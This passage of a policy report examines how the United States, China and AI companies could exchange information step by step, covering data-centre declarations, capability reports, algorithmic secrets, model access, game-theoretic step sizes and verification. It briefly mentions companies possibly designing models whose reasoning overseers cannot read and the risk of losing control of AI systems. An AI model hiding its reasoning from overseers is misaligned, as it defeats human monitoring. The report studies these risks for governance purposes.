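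Safety procedures are less risky to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know. But reading a procedure does not show the receiver whether anyone follows it. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that states and companies tend to use standard-setting to advance their own interests. One procedure that seems worth settling very early is a common definition of an AI incident and of what a notice should contain. Without it, a side that hears nothing cannot tell whether its rival had no incidents, hid one, or had one it did not think counted.

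### Data centres, unreleased models and algorithms

The scores for data centres rely mainly on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They measure data centres in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. Sites with hundreds of thousands of these chips use as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial images as very useful for finding sites with 10,000 chips or more and somewhat useful at 1,000, but give them no role at 100.

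Small sites are harder to find, but they are also slow. By the same estimates, 100,000 chips could carry out 10²⁴ calculations in under three hours, while 100 chips would need almost four months. That many calculations is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Because a rival can already find the largest sites from above, a government that left them off a declaration would run a high risk of being caught, and an honest list of them gives away fairly little.

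Chip counts are less reliable than locations. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so even an honest government might not know its own total. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that states may also refuse to let anyone track the chips at military sites. A declaration that covers only civilian sites still has some value, but the receiver should not treat it as an upper limit on the rival's chips.

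A chip count also becomes a less reliable measure of capability over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, a developer could match it a year later, in the same training time, with about 33,000 chips at the slow rate or 1,700 at the fast one. A receiver who judges even an accurate count by last year's standard could therefore underestimate the sender's capability.

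Capability reports go out of date even faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates that better algorithms bring about a threefold gain each year, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. The computing used to train the most advanced models has also grown about fivefold a year. Combined, these trends increase effective computing power about 15-fold a year, so it doubles roughly every three months. If that pace continues, within a year a report on an unreleased model will describe a generation weaker than the newest one.

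Algorithmic secrets get the highest score for helping a rival because their value can outlast any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare them with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run that model immediately, but someone who learns a better training method can use it in every later model. If a developer had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it, the advantage would have carried over to each new generation of models. Some of the most important techniques are also simple enough to leak in a conversation, so a sender cannot expect the receiver to contain them.

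How much a secret helps depends on who receives it. A training method is of little direct use to a developer without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though it could sell the method to someone who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks and others for years, which is why the last score in the table is a range. A sender could start with a technique it expects others to discover soon anyway. But an idea that looks minor to its inventor may solve a problem that has held the rival up for months.

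The amount of detail can matter as much as the category. A full record of a training run scores 4 because it may contain much of the method. A notice that a run will start next month and use a certain amount of computing reveals far less. For capabilities, a government could likewise disclose whether a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold without disclosing its exact score.

### The gradual proposals

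Most recent proposals for the United States and China begin near the top of the table. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* endorses a suggestion by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that the two governments open official channels, develop non-binding safety guidelines and share limited information on misuse and incidents. An article in China-US Focus also recommends starting with AI failures and accidents, and with basic safety principles for high-risk uses. A paper from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for small steps over grand bargains because trust is so low.

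The Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes a little further, arguing that getting the two countries to adopt the same safety rules matters far less than helping each of them build AI more safely. To that end, they could share information about emerging threats and the best ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. Sharing detection methods needs care, because these include the testing techniques that Bucknall and colleagues consider sensitive.

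Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also favours a gradual process but rejects bargaining over each item. It recommends that technical experts talk regularly about assessing and reducing risks, and that red lines and limits on releases wait until some trust has returned. Sharing without bargaining seems sensible for incident definitions and faulty tests, because a side loses little if it gets nothing back. It would work badly for training records or model access, because a side that keeps sharing regardless of the response has no protection against a rival that exploits it.

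Scher and colleagues set out a longer sequence, which they describe as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders jointly renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both governments track chips and research, and declare a limited part of what they find.
2. Senior officials set up secure channels. Each year the governments exchange confidential accounts of their most consequential AI systems, covering purpose, capabilities, hardware, and the locations and capacities of data centres. They leave out model weights and algorithms. They also give notice of major training runs and deployments.
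3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The limits take effect in a formal agreement that other countries join. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations.
5. Governments use the time gained to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and keeps the safeguards in place.

The scenario follows nearly the same order as the table, except that it puts capabilities and data centres in the same step. It would be safer to separate them. Data centre locations change slowly and a rival can check them from satellite images, so they suit an early annual declaration. Capabilities change too fast for a yearly declaration, and disclosing them exactly could make a close race more dangerous, as the models in the previous section showed. The scenario also gives only a timetable, with no rule for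 deciding when the two governments are ready for the next stage or what one should do if the other's declaration lacks detail.

This sequence never includes algorithms because it leads towards the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, which aims to stop research that leads to superintelligence. A government that shared its best techniques would spread the knowledge the agreement is meant to restrict. The draft agreement also gives states no access to models they did not train, unless the owner allows it.

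Barnett, who works at the same institute, makes a shorter proposal that the two governments could act on sooner. They would tell each other where their major data centres are and keep each other up to date on the capabilities of AI systems inside their companies. He argues that this would lay the diplomatic groundwork for verification later and help each government see whether its rival was approaching a catastrophically dangerous system, which both would need to know to decide when to stop.

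The second reason is a good one, but acting on it risks telling a close rival exactly how close it is. Disclosing only whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold would reduce that risk but not remove it, because a "yes" still reveals progress. The two governments would still need to agree beforehand on how each will respond to a "yes".

A government can share only what it knows. Barnett warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials learned it existed. He therefore recommends that governments require their own developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. States need this domestic reporting before they take most of the steps in the table, because a government that unknowingly gives an incomplete account will look as if it cheated when the missing information comes out.

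### Opening internal models to rivals

AI companies often use their newest models themselves before releasing them. A proposal called internal model transparency would require a company to let researchers at other companies use any model it uses internally. This is meant to weaken the incentive to automate AI research. A company whose model is very good at programming can use it to build better models for everything else. If its rivals can use the same model, the company has less to gain from racing to build such a model.

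Model access differs from handing over an algorithm because the company lets its rival use the finished model but can keep its methods and weights. The rival also has less to check, since it needs to confirm only that the model on offer is the one the company uses. Even that is difficult because the company could serve a weakened version, charge prices that nobody would pay or hide a better model, so model access scores only 3 for ease of checking in the table.

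Access can also help a rival catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says that "distillation attacks", together with evasion of American export controls, have let Chinese AI follow closely behind the leaders. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models, but the concern applies directly to a plan that would give rivals access to the best models. According to the proposal itself, the plan would probably speed up AI progress at first by bringing companies that had fallen behind back into the race.

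Model access has an unusual advantage as a step in an exchange because the sender can switch it off. The sender cannot recover what the rival has already learned, but it can end access as soon as the rival stops reciprocating. A cautious version would begin by giving a few safety researchers on each side a limited number of requests to a model that is due for release soon. The researchers could look for faults that the developer had missed, while the limit would make large-scale distillation harder.

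### Total research transparency

The sharpest alternative to a gradual exchange is AI 2040, a plan published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, describes it as a proposal for about a decade of slower and more open development, not a prediction. According to the blogger hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the United States and China would first declare their computing infrastructure and pause the training of new models. Training would resume only after long negotiations, under a rule called total research transparency.

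Under this rule, almost every algorithm, experiment and training run would become public immediately. Anyone could see what a company's researchers see and pay to run any experiment those researchers can run. Model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, along with some of the training data. The plan therefore moves almost directly from sharing information about data centres to sharing algorithmic secrets.

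The declarations come first because publication would do little good if either side could train models in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The governments would then move those chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could inspect.

The best argument for publishing everything is that outsiders do not know in advance which facts will matter. A researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran a review of the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems, and describes this problem in Planned Obsolescence. METR had to show that each question bore directly on that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company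 lawyers and press officers went over the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see all of them. When more people could discuss the material, they raised many points that the group had not considered.

A serious criticism of any item-by-item exchange is that two rivals could reciprocate honestly for years and both overlook a danger because neither knew to ask about it. A partial remedy is to let the receiver choose some of the items, or to allow a few open questions at each step.

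Publication would also change what companies want to discover. Many researchers think it is useful to be able to read current models' reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore designs that would make that reasoning unreadable, in case a rival does so first. If every discovery became public immediately, such a design would bring no lasting advantage. As in Gan's model, this works only if no lab can hide its best work.

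Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan gives China the leader's algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But a deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better verification cannot solve this, because the two sides would still disagree about who should end up ahead. The METR researcher supports total transparency but concedes that it would wipe out extremely valuable company secrets and a large part of the American lead, and expects governments to settle for a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

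The plan's defenders reply that catching up is part of the purpose. If several companies in several countries have similar models, no single company or government can use AI to dominate the rest. A lead is also worth less when both governments have agreed to limit the pace. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would feel any need for such a deal, since it leads in many other industries and may not stay behind in AI. One of the plan's authors answered that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up.

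That reply explains why a government that is behind would sign, but it largely confirms Friedman's point about the leader. A leader that fears losing control of its own AI more than it fears losing the race might still accept the plan. Others would probably accept only when the two sides were nearly level and each had about as much to learn as to give away. Total transparency could therefore be a late step between equals, but it is a poor opening offer from a leader. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project itself gives the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and gives an agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years.

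Immediate publication can also spread a technique before governments decide whether to ban it. In one of the plan's own examples, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents argue until they agree on a ban. By then everyone has seen the result, including anyone running a secret project. The critical essay objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. Disclosing the result to the other government first, then publishing after a short delay, would at least give the two sides time to decide before the technique spread.

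The AI Futures Project also considers more restricted systems. In one, auditors from both countries work inside secure sites and only approved reports come out, though researchers can still go home. In the strictest, researchers and auditors stay inside and cannot communicate with anyone outside. The group guesses very roughly that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 percent under the system of approved reports and 14 percent under the strictest system. If these guesses are about right, moderate secrecy protects less than a leader might hope. But the group says it has no security expertise, and the estimates are too uncertain to settle which system to choose.

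Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, and treat AI 2040 as a distant possible endpoint. His early measures include notifications, crisis hotlines, supervised access to declared civilian data centres and joint tests for specific catastrophic capabilities. The danger is delay, because the later steps may no longer help if two governments spend five years exchanging incident notices. Barnett points out that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and that governments could not reverse some developments, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

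Two rivals may be able to reach total research transparency in smaller steps. Most of the risk in sharing everything comes at the start, when the leader would reveal all the research it has accumulated. After that, sharing each month's new results is a modest step, and either side can withhold its own. The rivals could therefore begin with new findings in one narrow field, such as ways to keep a model's reasoning readable, and release older secrets gradually, starting with those the other side has probably already worked out.

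## Setting the size of the first step and the pace of increase

After two rivals choose what to share, they must decide how much to risk at first and how quickly to increase that risk. A small first step limits the possible loss, but it may reveal almost nothing about the other side's intentions, because even a rival that plans to exploit the exchange can easily respond honestly.

### When a first step is informative

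In the 1990s, the economist Joel Watson developed the main argument for starting small. He suggests that partners who are unsure of each other's motives can begin on a small scale, so that a partner with nothing to gain from lasting cooperation cheats early, when the stakes are low. His example is treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals. States rarely make one huge agreement quickly, because if one side cheated, the result would be disastrous for the side that kept its word.

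In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson 1999), the partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Starting small is the only outcome that survives a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate their plan. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson 2002) looks for the plans that serve the partners best. In these plans, the stakes again generally start small and grow, and good and bad partners are quickly told apart. Two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

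The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a first concession shows good intentions when it is a costly signal, meaning an act that a party with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will take more risk to achieve mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will. A concession that an exploiter would also make is not evidence of trustworthiness, even if it looks generous.

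A first disclosure is better evidence of a side's intentions if a side that planned to defect would lose something by making it. A company that plans to leave the exchange as soon as it is ahead loses almost nothing by reporting a fault in a safety test that everyone uses. A government with similar plans loses little by declaring data centres that satellites would find anyway. Both disclosures are useful, but neither is good evidence of intentions. Advance notice of each major training run would be better evidence, if the rival could check it, because a side that hoped to pull ahead in secret would give up the chance of surprise.

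Kydd's model has two steps, and both sides move at the same time. A trustworthy side has the preferences of a trust dilemma, and an exploiter has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give these illustrative payoffs:

| | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy side | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
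| Exploiter | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The payoffs at the first step are these numbers multiplied by *α*, the size of the first step relative to the second. Each side thinks the other is trustworthy with probability *t*. Suppose that trustworthy sides cooperate at the first step, and at the second step cooperate only with a rival that did so too. An exploiter can then do one of two things:

- **Defect at once.** It gains 2*α* from a trustworthy rival and nothing from another exploiter, so it expects 2*αt*.
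- **Pretend to be trustworthy.** It gets *α* now and 2 later from a trustworthy rival, but loses *α* to another exploiter. It expects *t*(*α* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*α*.

An exploiter does at least as well by defecting at once when *α* ≥ 2*t*. By a similar calculation, a trustworthy side will risk cooperating as long as *α* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), or at any step size if *t* is 1/2 or more. Between these limits, the first step fully separates trustworthy sides from exploiters.

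| Chance that the rival is trustworthy | Smallest informative first step | Largest first step a trustworthy side will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 of the second | 0.25 of the second |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | No limit |

The first step has to be larger when trust is higher, because an exploiter that expects to meet a trustworthy rival has more to gain by waiting. Some suitable size exists at every level of trust above zero, which is why Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that states that want only security can always find a way to reassure each other. But at low trust the range of suitable sizes is very narrow. If two governments each saw a 10 percent chance that the other was trustworthy, the first step would need to be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second, and nobody can value a disclosure that precisely.

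Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played the game 8,046 times in total. A computer randomly assigned each player to be trustworthy or an exploiter. Players knew their own type, but knew only the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The first step ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the size of the second, and payoffs at the second step ranged from nothing to one dollar.

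The results support Kydd's mechanism. When the first step was smallest, trustworthy players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was weak evidence of good intentions. When it was largest, they made nearly 85 percent, but few players cooperated. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate at the second step when the first was medium-sized.

Pairs of trustworthy players still failed to cooperate far more often than the model predicts. Across all levels of trust, their rate of mutual cooperation peaked at just over 40 percent, when the first step was 0.6 times the size of the second. With a 2/3 chance of a trustworthy partner, it peaked at 54 percent. With a 1/3 chance, these pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even after medium first steps, though under the model at least one of those steps should have worked.

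Many players seem to have earned less because they were too suspicious. In conditions where a trustworthy player should have cooperated at the first step, players refused 43 percent of the time. In one of these conditions, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents and refusing earned 65. Players who refused also learned less from a partner's cooperation. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for players who cooperated. A government that is just as suspicious could fail to recognise an informative concession.

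### An exploiter that waits

Company A can share information with a total stake of 100 and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that B is trustworthy. The standard payoffs from the start of the report apply: an answered step is worth its stake, an unanswered one loses A twice the stake, and B gains 1.5 times the stake by withholding. If A shares everything at once, it expects

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

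A would need to be at least two-thirds sure of B to break even. Suppose it instead shares in two steps, with stakes of 5 and 95, and stops if B gives nothing back at the first. If an exploiter would betray A immediately, A loses only 10 to it and expects

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = +56.

If an exploiter would answer the first step honestly and betray A at the second, A gains 5 and then loses 190, so it expects

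0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 185 = −14.

The exploiter has a strong reason to wait, because it gains 7.5 by betraying A at once but 147.5 by giving one honest answer first. If every exploiter would wait, B's honest answer leaves A as unsure about B as before, and A should keep its gain of 5 and refuse the second step.

A could make the first step large enough that an exploiter would take what it can get immediately instead of waiting for the second. If the two steps add up to 100, the first must be at least 75. But at 75, A loses 150 if B is an exploiter, so A's expected gain is zero. With these payoffs and a 0.6 chance that B is trustworthy, no division into two steps both exposes a patient exploiter and leaves A better off.

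Small steps work better if some exploiters are impatient. Suppose a quarter of them would betray A even for a stake of 5, perhaps because they expect the exchange to collapse soon. After an honest first answer, the chance that B is trustworthy rises from 60 to 67 percent, which is just enough to make the second step worth taking. An exploiter gains by waiting one more step if the next stake, multiplied by the continuation probability *w*, is more than a third of the current stake. Rising stakes therefore expose only exploiters who think the next step is unlikely or who care little about the future.

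In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel models someone who repeatedly takes advice from an informed party, who may be a friend or a patient enemy. The enemy typically gives honest advice until it is credible, then lies when enough depends on the answer. A double agent does the same by passing on real secrets until the people who receive them will believe an important lie. But the enemy can build credibility only with advice that is both accurate and valuable, so the receiver gains something before the betrayal. The more the receiver has gained, the more it can later risk without a net loss.

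An experiment shows how tempting a large second step can be. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, had 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin play a total of 1,100 two-step games, with a new partner each time. At each step, players could either pull a number of points towards themselves or push three times as many to their partner. The stakes of the two steps always added up to 10, but the split between them varied.

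| Share of the stake in the second step | Cooperated at the first step | Cooperated at the second step | Points earned by a pair, from 20 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

When the second step carried 90 percent of the stake, most players cooperated at the first step and very few at the second. Pairs earned most when the second stake was about one and a half to two times the first. In the experiment by Yoder and Haynes, the best first step overall was 0.6 of the second, so the second was about 1.7 times the first. It is encouraging that the two results agree, because the games had different payoffs, but both games had only two steps. A's plan to go from 5 to 95 is a nineteenfold increase.

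### Risking only what the exchange has earned

A safer rule is that A never risks losing more at the next step than it has gained so far. A loses twice its stake if B doesn't answer, so its next stake can be at most half of its total gains. If A starts with a stake of 1 and B answers, A can stake 0.5 next, which brings its gains to 1.5 if B answers again. It can then stake 0.75, which brings them to 2.25. Total gains grow by half at each step, and after *n* answered steps they are 1.5^(*n* − 1). They first pass 100 at the thirteenth step, reaching about 130.

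A can lose at most 2 overall, at the first step. If B betrays it later, A loses at most what it has already gained. Suppose A reduces the thirteenth stake so that the total is exactly 100, as in the earlier example. If there is a 0.6 chance that B is trustworthy and the exchange lasts long enough, A expects to gain at least 59, no matter when an exploiter would strike. A can follow this rule without working out what kind of exploiter it might be facing.

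It does require several other things to be true:

- A can divide what it shares into pieces of roughly the right value.
- A can tell how much it has gained and how much it could lose, in comparable terms.
- A discovers a betrayal before it takes the next step.
- An unanswered disclosure never costs A more than twice its stake.
- A cares about its own gains and losses, and not about how far ahead B gets.

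Information often fails to meet these conditions. Twelve useful warnings about faulty tests may not make up for the loss of a training method that helps a company's rival for years. The last condition is the hardest to meet in a race. If B cooperates twelve times and then betrays A at the thirteenth step of the original schedule, A is back at zero, but B has gained about 151. A may therefore lose the race even though it has no net loss from the exchange.

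Thirteen exchanges also take time. If each disclosure, check and reply takes a month, the thirteenth comes a year after the first. By the estimates in the previous section, the effective computing power behind the most advanced models could grow about 15-fold in that year. If the two sides exchange declarations only once a year, they need twelve years. A can save time by accepting a larger possible loss at the start:

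| First stake | Most that A can lose | Exchanges until gains pass 100 | Chance of getting that far if *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13 | 28% |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 43% |
| 10 | 20 | 7 | 53% |
| 25 | 50 | 5 | 66% |

In the last column, B always answers, and only outside events, such as a political crisis, can end the exchange. Even then, the most cautious schedule will probably end before it reaches the valuable steps. If *w* is below 2/3, the stakes grow too slowly to make up for the risk that the next step never happens, so each later step adds less to A's expected gains than the one before. In a fast race, two sides would do better to start with a disclosure that risks the largest loss they can bear than with the smallest possible one.

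Rivals can also shorten the time between steps. Two companies that can reproduce each other's test results in an afternoon could complete several exchanges in a week. Governments that need months to approve each reply will complete only a few steps before the technology changes, so it is harder for them to keep each step small.

### Why a known last step invites betrayal

If selfish players know which step is the last, they have a reason to withhold from the start, as with Schelling's instalments. Some people cooperate anyway, so real exchanges do not always break down completely. But rising stakes make the problem worse, because the last step, where good behaviour earns no future reward, is also the largest.

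In Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment, both players knew that the second step was the last. In games with something at stake in both steps, players cooperated in 44 percent of their choices at the first step and 20 percent at the second. In the last ten of the twenty games that each student played, these figures fell to 35 and 11 percent. Both players cooperated at the first step in 232 games, but both cooperated again in only 26 of those. A partner's cooperation at the first step was therefore a poor guide to what they would do at the second.

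A fixed end can also prevent a gradual exchange from starting. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) explain in *Building trust* that the remaining relationship is worth less after every round, so the side taking the risk has less and less reason to raise the stakes. In an earlier experiment they cite, employers and workers knew how many rounds they would play, and the successful pairs had high wages and high effort from the beginning rather than building up to them.

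Rivals that agree to share a fixed list of secrets in a fixed order know which step will be the last. They could avoid this by leaving the number of steps open, or by ending the list with an item that both sides must keep renewing, such as capability reports. Either approach helps only if neither side privately knows when the exchange will end. A company that expects a breakthrough next month may know that the current step is the last one it cares about, while its rival still expects years of cooperation.

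If the exchange must end, reducing the stakes gradually beforehand may limit the damage. By the earlier calculation, an exploiter waits for the next step if its stake, multiplied by *w*, is more than a third of the current one. Suppose the largest step has a stake of 43 and is followed by steps with stakes of 16, 6 and 3. With *w* at 0.9, an exploiter that expects A to keep sharing does slightly better by waiting each time, and betrays A only at the final step, where A loses 6. If the exchange had ended at its largest step, A would have lost 86. The schedule depends on the exploiter being patient, since an impatient one would still betray A at the largest step.

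### When gradual steps beat a sudden start

Two sides with good intentions may also fail to cooperate because each is unsure of the other. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem with 256 people, mostly students, in Beijing. They played in groups of four, and in each period every member decided whether to contribute a set number of points. If all four contributed, each got back double their contribution. If anyone refused, those who had contributed lost their points. Nobody could gain by exploiting the others, so this was a trust dilemma.

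Ye and colleagues compared three ways of reaching the same high stake, which was 14 points in most sessions. Some groups faced it from the start. Others played for 2 points in each of six periods and then jumped to the high stake. For the remaining groups, the stake rose from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 before reaching the high stake. Members could not communicate and did not know the later stakes or how many periods there would be.

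In the twelfth period, everyone contributed in 61 percent of the groups that had built up gradually, 33 percent of those that had jumped, and 17 percent of those that had started high. Each percentage comes from only 18 groups, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the poor result after the jump suggests that six successful small steps did little to convince people that the others would take a much larger risk. Rivals that have exchanged contact points and incident notices for years may likewise doubt each other when they first discuss access to unreleased models.

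Some of the trust carried over to strangers. After the twelfth period, Ye and colleagues mixed everyone into new groups and kept the stake high. People from the gradual groups were at first 12 percentage points more likely than the others to contribute, but they became less willing when their new partners did not contribute. A good exchange with one rival could make a company more open to another, though probably not for long if the new partner holds back.

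Gradual steps have a disadvantage that this experiment could not show, because its groups could not choose their own pace. Kartal and colleagues compared gradual trust with all-or-nothing trust. In their game, 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz played as senders, who decided whether to trust, or receivers, who decided whether to return that trust or keep the money. In some sessions senders could choose low, medium or high trust, and in others only high trust or none. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another, so nobody knew which would be last.

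One in every eight receivers was a computer that always returned trust. In the basic version, pairs with the gradual option achieved 33 percent of the possible joint gains, compared with 46 percent for pairs with the all-or-nothing choice. In the riskiest version, three more of every eight receivers were computers that always cheated, and trust brought senders a smaller reward. Pairs with the gradual option then achieved 13 percent of the possible joint gains, compared with 1 percent for pairs with the all-or-nothing choice. In two versions with intermediate risk, joint gains did not differ significantly between the two groups.

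Gradual steps are most useful when a side would otherwise refuse to share anything. In the basic version, full trust was worth the risk to a sender who thought more than 16 percent of receivers were trustworthy. Many senders were willing to take that risk, so the option of starting low mostly delayed the larger gains. In the riskiest version, the threshold was 33 percent and trustworthy receivers were rarer, so most senders trusted only when they could start small. Two hostile governments are probably closer to the riskiest version. Companies that already have good reason to trust each other could lose a lot by starting with a long series of trivial disclosures.

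The same experiment provides some evidence of exploiters who wait. In the basic version with the gradual option, human receivers reciprocated low trust in the first round 59 percent of the time, but high trust only 24 percent. Starting low was still the best strategy for a sender who had the choice, even when it reduced the pair's combined earnings. So a cautious side may be right to insist on small steps even though both sides would gain more, on average, from larger ones.

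*Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban and Rigdon, 2008) compared small, rising investments with a single investment, falling investments, and a version in which investors could choose any pattern. The results were mixed, so we can't assume that gradual increases reliably create trust in every kind of exchange.

### Testing GRIT in the laboratory

The experiments described so far leave out the public announcements that are central to GRIT, Osgood's scheme of small unilateral concessions. The psychologists Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested such announcements in *Inducing Trust* (1968). Students played a simulated arms race in which they could turn missiles into factories for peaceful use. Some unknowingly faced a programmed opponent that made small conciliatory moves, in some cases after truthfully announcing them. Others faced a programmed opponent that matched their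 previous moves, or played against another student. Students cooperated more when the opponent honestly announced its conciliatory moves than when they played each other. Matching also worked well, so the experiment does not show that rivals need the whole of GRIT.

Ten years later, Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory research on each part of Osgood's scheme and found that it generally supported the scheme, including announcing a conciliatory move in advance, carrying it out as announced, and keeping the ability to retaliate. This fits the theory of costly signals fairly well, because the other side can check whether an announced move happens, and a party that breaks its public word damages its own credibility.

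But an experiment with a programmed opponent mainly tests whether a concession gets a good response. It shows much less about whether a real initiator can risk making one. The program had no secrets to protect and no domestic critics, and it could not lose a war if the student took advantage of it.

### What student experiments can show about states and firms

Students are a reasonable choice for testing whether a mechanism works at all. Yoder and Haynes designed their game to favour cooperation, explained the payoffs, and told players the exact odds of meeting a trustworthy partner. If people often fail to reassure each other under such easy conditions, there is reason to doubt that states, which know far less, will always succeed. Yoder and Haynes also argue that policymakers may be more experienced and calculating than students. In that case, the experiment's step-size effects should hold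 for policymakers too, and its low cooperation rates may understate how often policymakers would cooperate.

The small sums are a more serious limitation. The average participant earned about $3 in Beijing, enough for one or two days of ordinary meals on campus, and about €33 in Vienna and Konstanz. Someone who would risk a few euros on a stranger might be much more cautious with a national secret. Andreoni and Samuelson found that players cooperated more readily when less was at stake, even though the stakes ranged only from a few cents to a couple of dollars. The rates of cooperation in these experiments are therefore poor predictors of how often governments or companies would cooperate.

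States and firms also make decisions differently from individuals. A company's researchers may want to answer a disclosure while its lawyers object, and a government may change after an election. Yoder and Haynes cite an experiment in which military officers differed from students in how they gathered information and responded to uncertainty, so even a study of individual professionals could give different results from a study of students. But organisations can write down a schedule of stakes and follow it, which should protect them from some of the excessive suspicion that cost students money.

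The findings that seem most likely to carry over are that very small steps reveal little, that sudden jumps lose much of the trust built by earlier steps, and that people cheat more when they know a step is the last. The best ratio between one step and the next is much less certain. Two rivals could begin by making each step about one and a half times as large as the last, which is close to what worked best in the two-step experiments, and slow the increase if they cannot tell whether the other side's answers are as valuable as their own.

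## Making a disclosure checkable without revealing too much

Raising the stakes gradually protects A only if A can detect cheating by B before taking the next step. A needs to know that B's disclosure is true and that B has left out nothing important. The omissions are usually harder to rule out. If B declares ten data centres, A can visit all ten and still not know whether there is an eleventh. B also wants to prove its claim without exposing anything else, so the transparency-security trade-off arises again.

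### Declarations, satellites and visits

The simplest check compares a declaration with what the receiver can see for itself. Suppose a government declares a site with 100,000 H100 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips alone need 70 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment need more. The receiver can look in satellite images for a building, a substation and a cooling plant of roughly the right size. If the site has a 400-megawatt power supply, the government may be planning to expand, or it may have left out most of its chips. The receiver can then ask what the extra power is for.

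In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues call such checks unilateral because a state can make them without its rival's help. They think these checks can show roughly what a rival has invested in chips and power, which makes a false declaration riskier. But they doubt that a state could use satellites, spies or hackers to learn reliably about every computation in a rival's data centres. A data centre used to train a forbidden model looks the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions.

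A visit can show whether the racks hold the declared chips, but inspectors don't always need to go inside. Under Cold War missile treaties, American inspectors worked for about two decades outside the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory. They could X-ray containers large enough to hold a banned missile without seeing how the factory made the permitted ones. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from advanced military equipment, so that they can later admit inspectors without worrying about exposing that equipment.

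A receiver can also learn from the people who work for its rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Governments could set these up with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A company with thousands of engineers would find it harder to keep a secret than a military project with thirty.

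### Tests by a trusted third party

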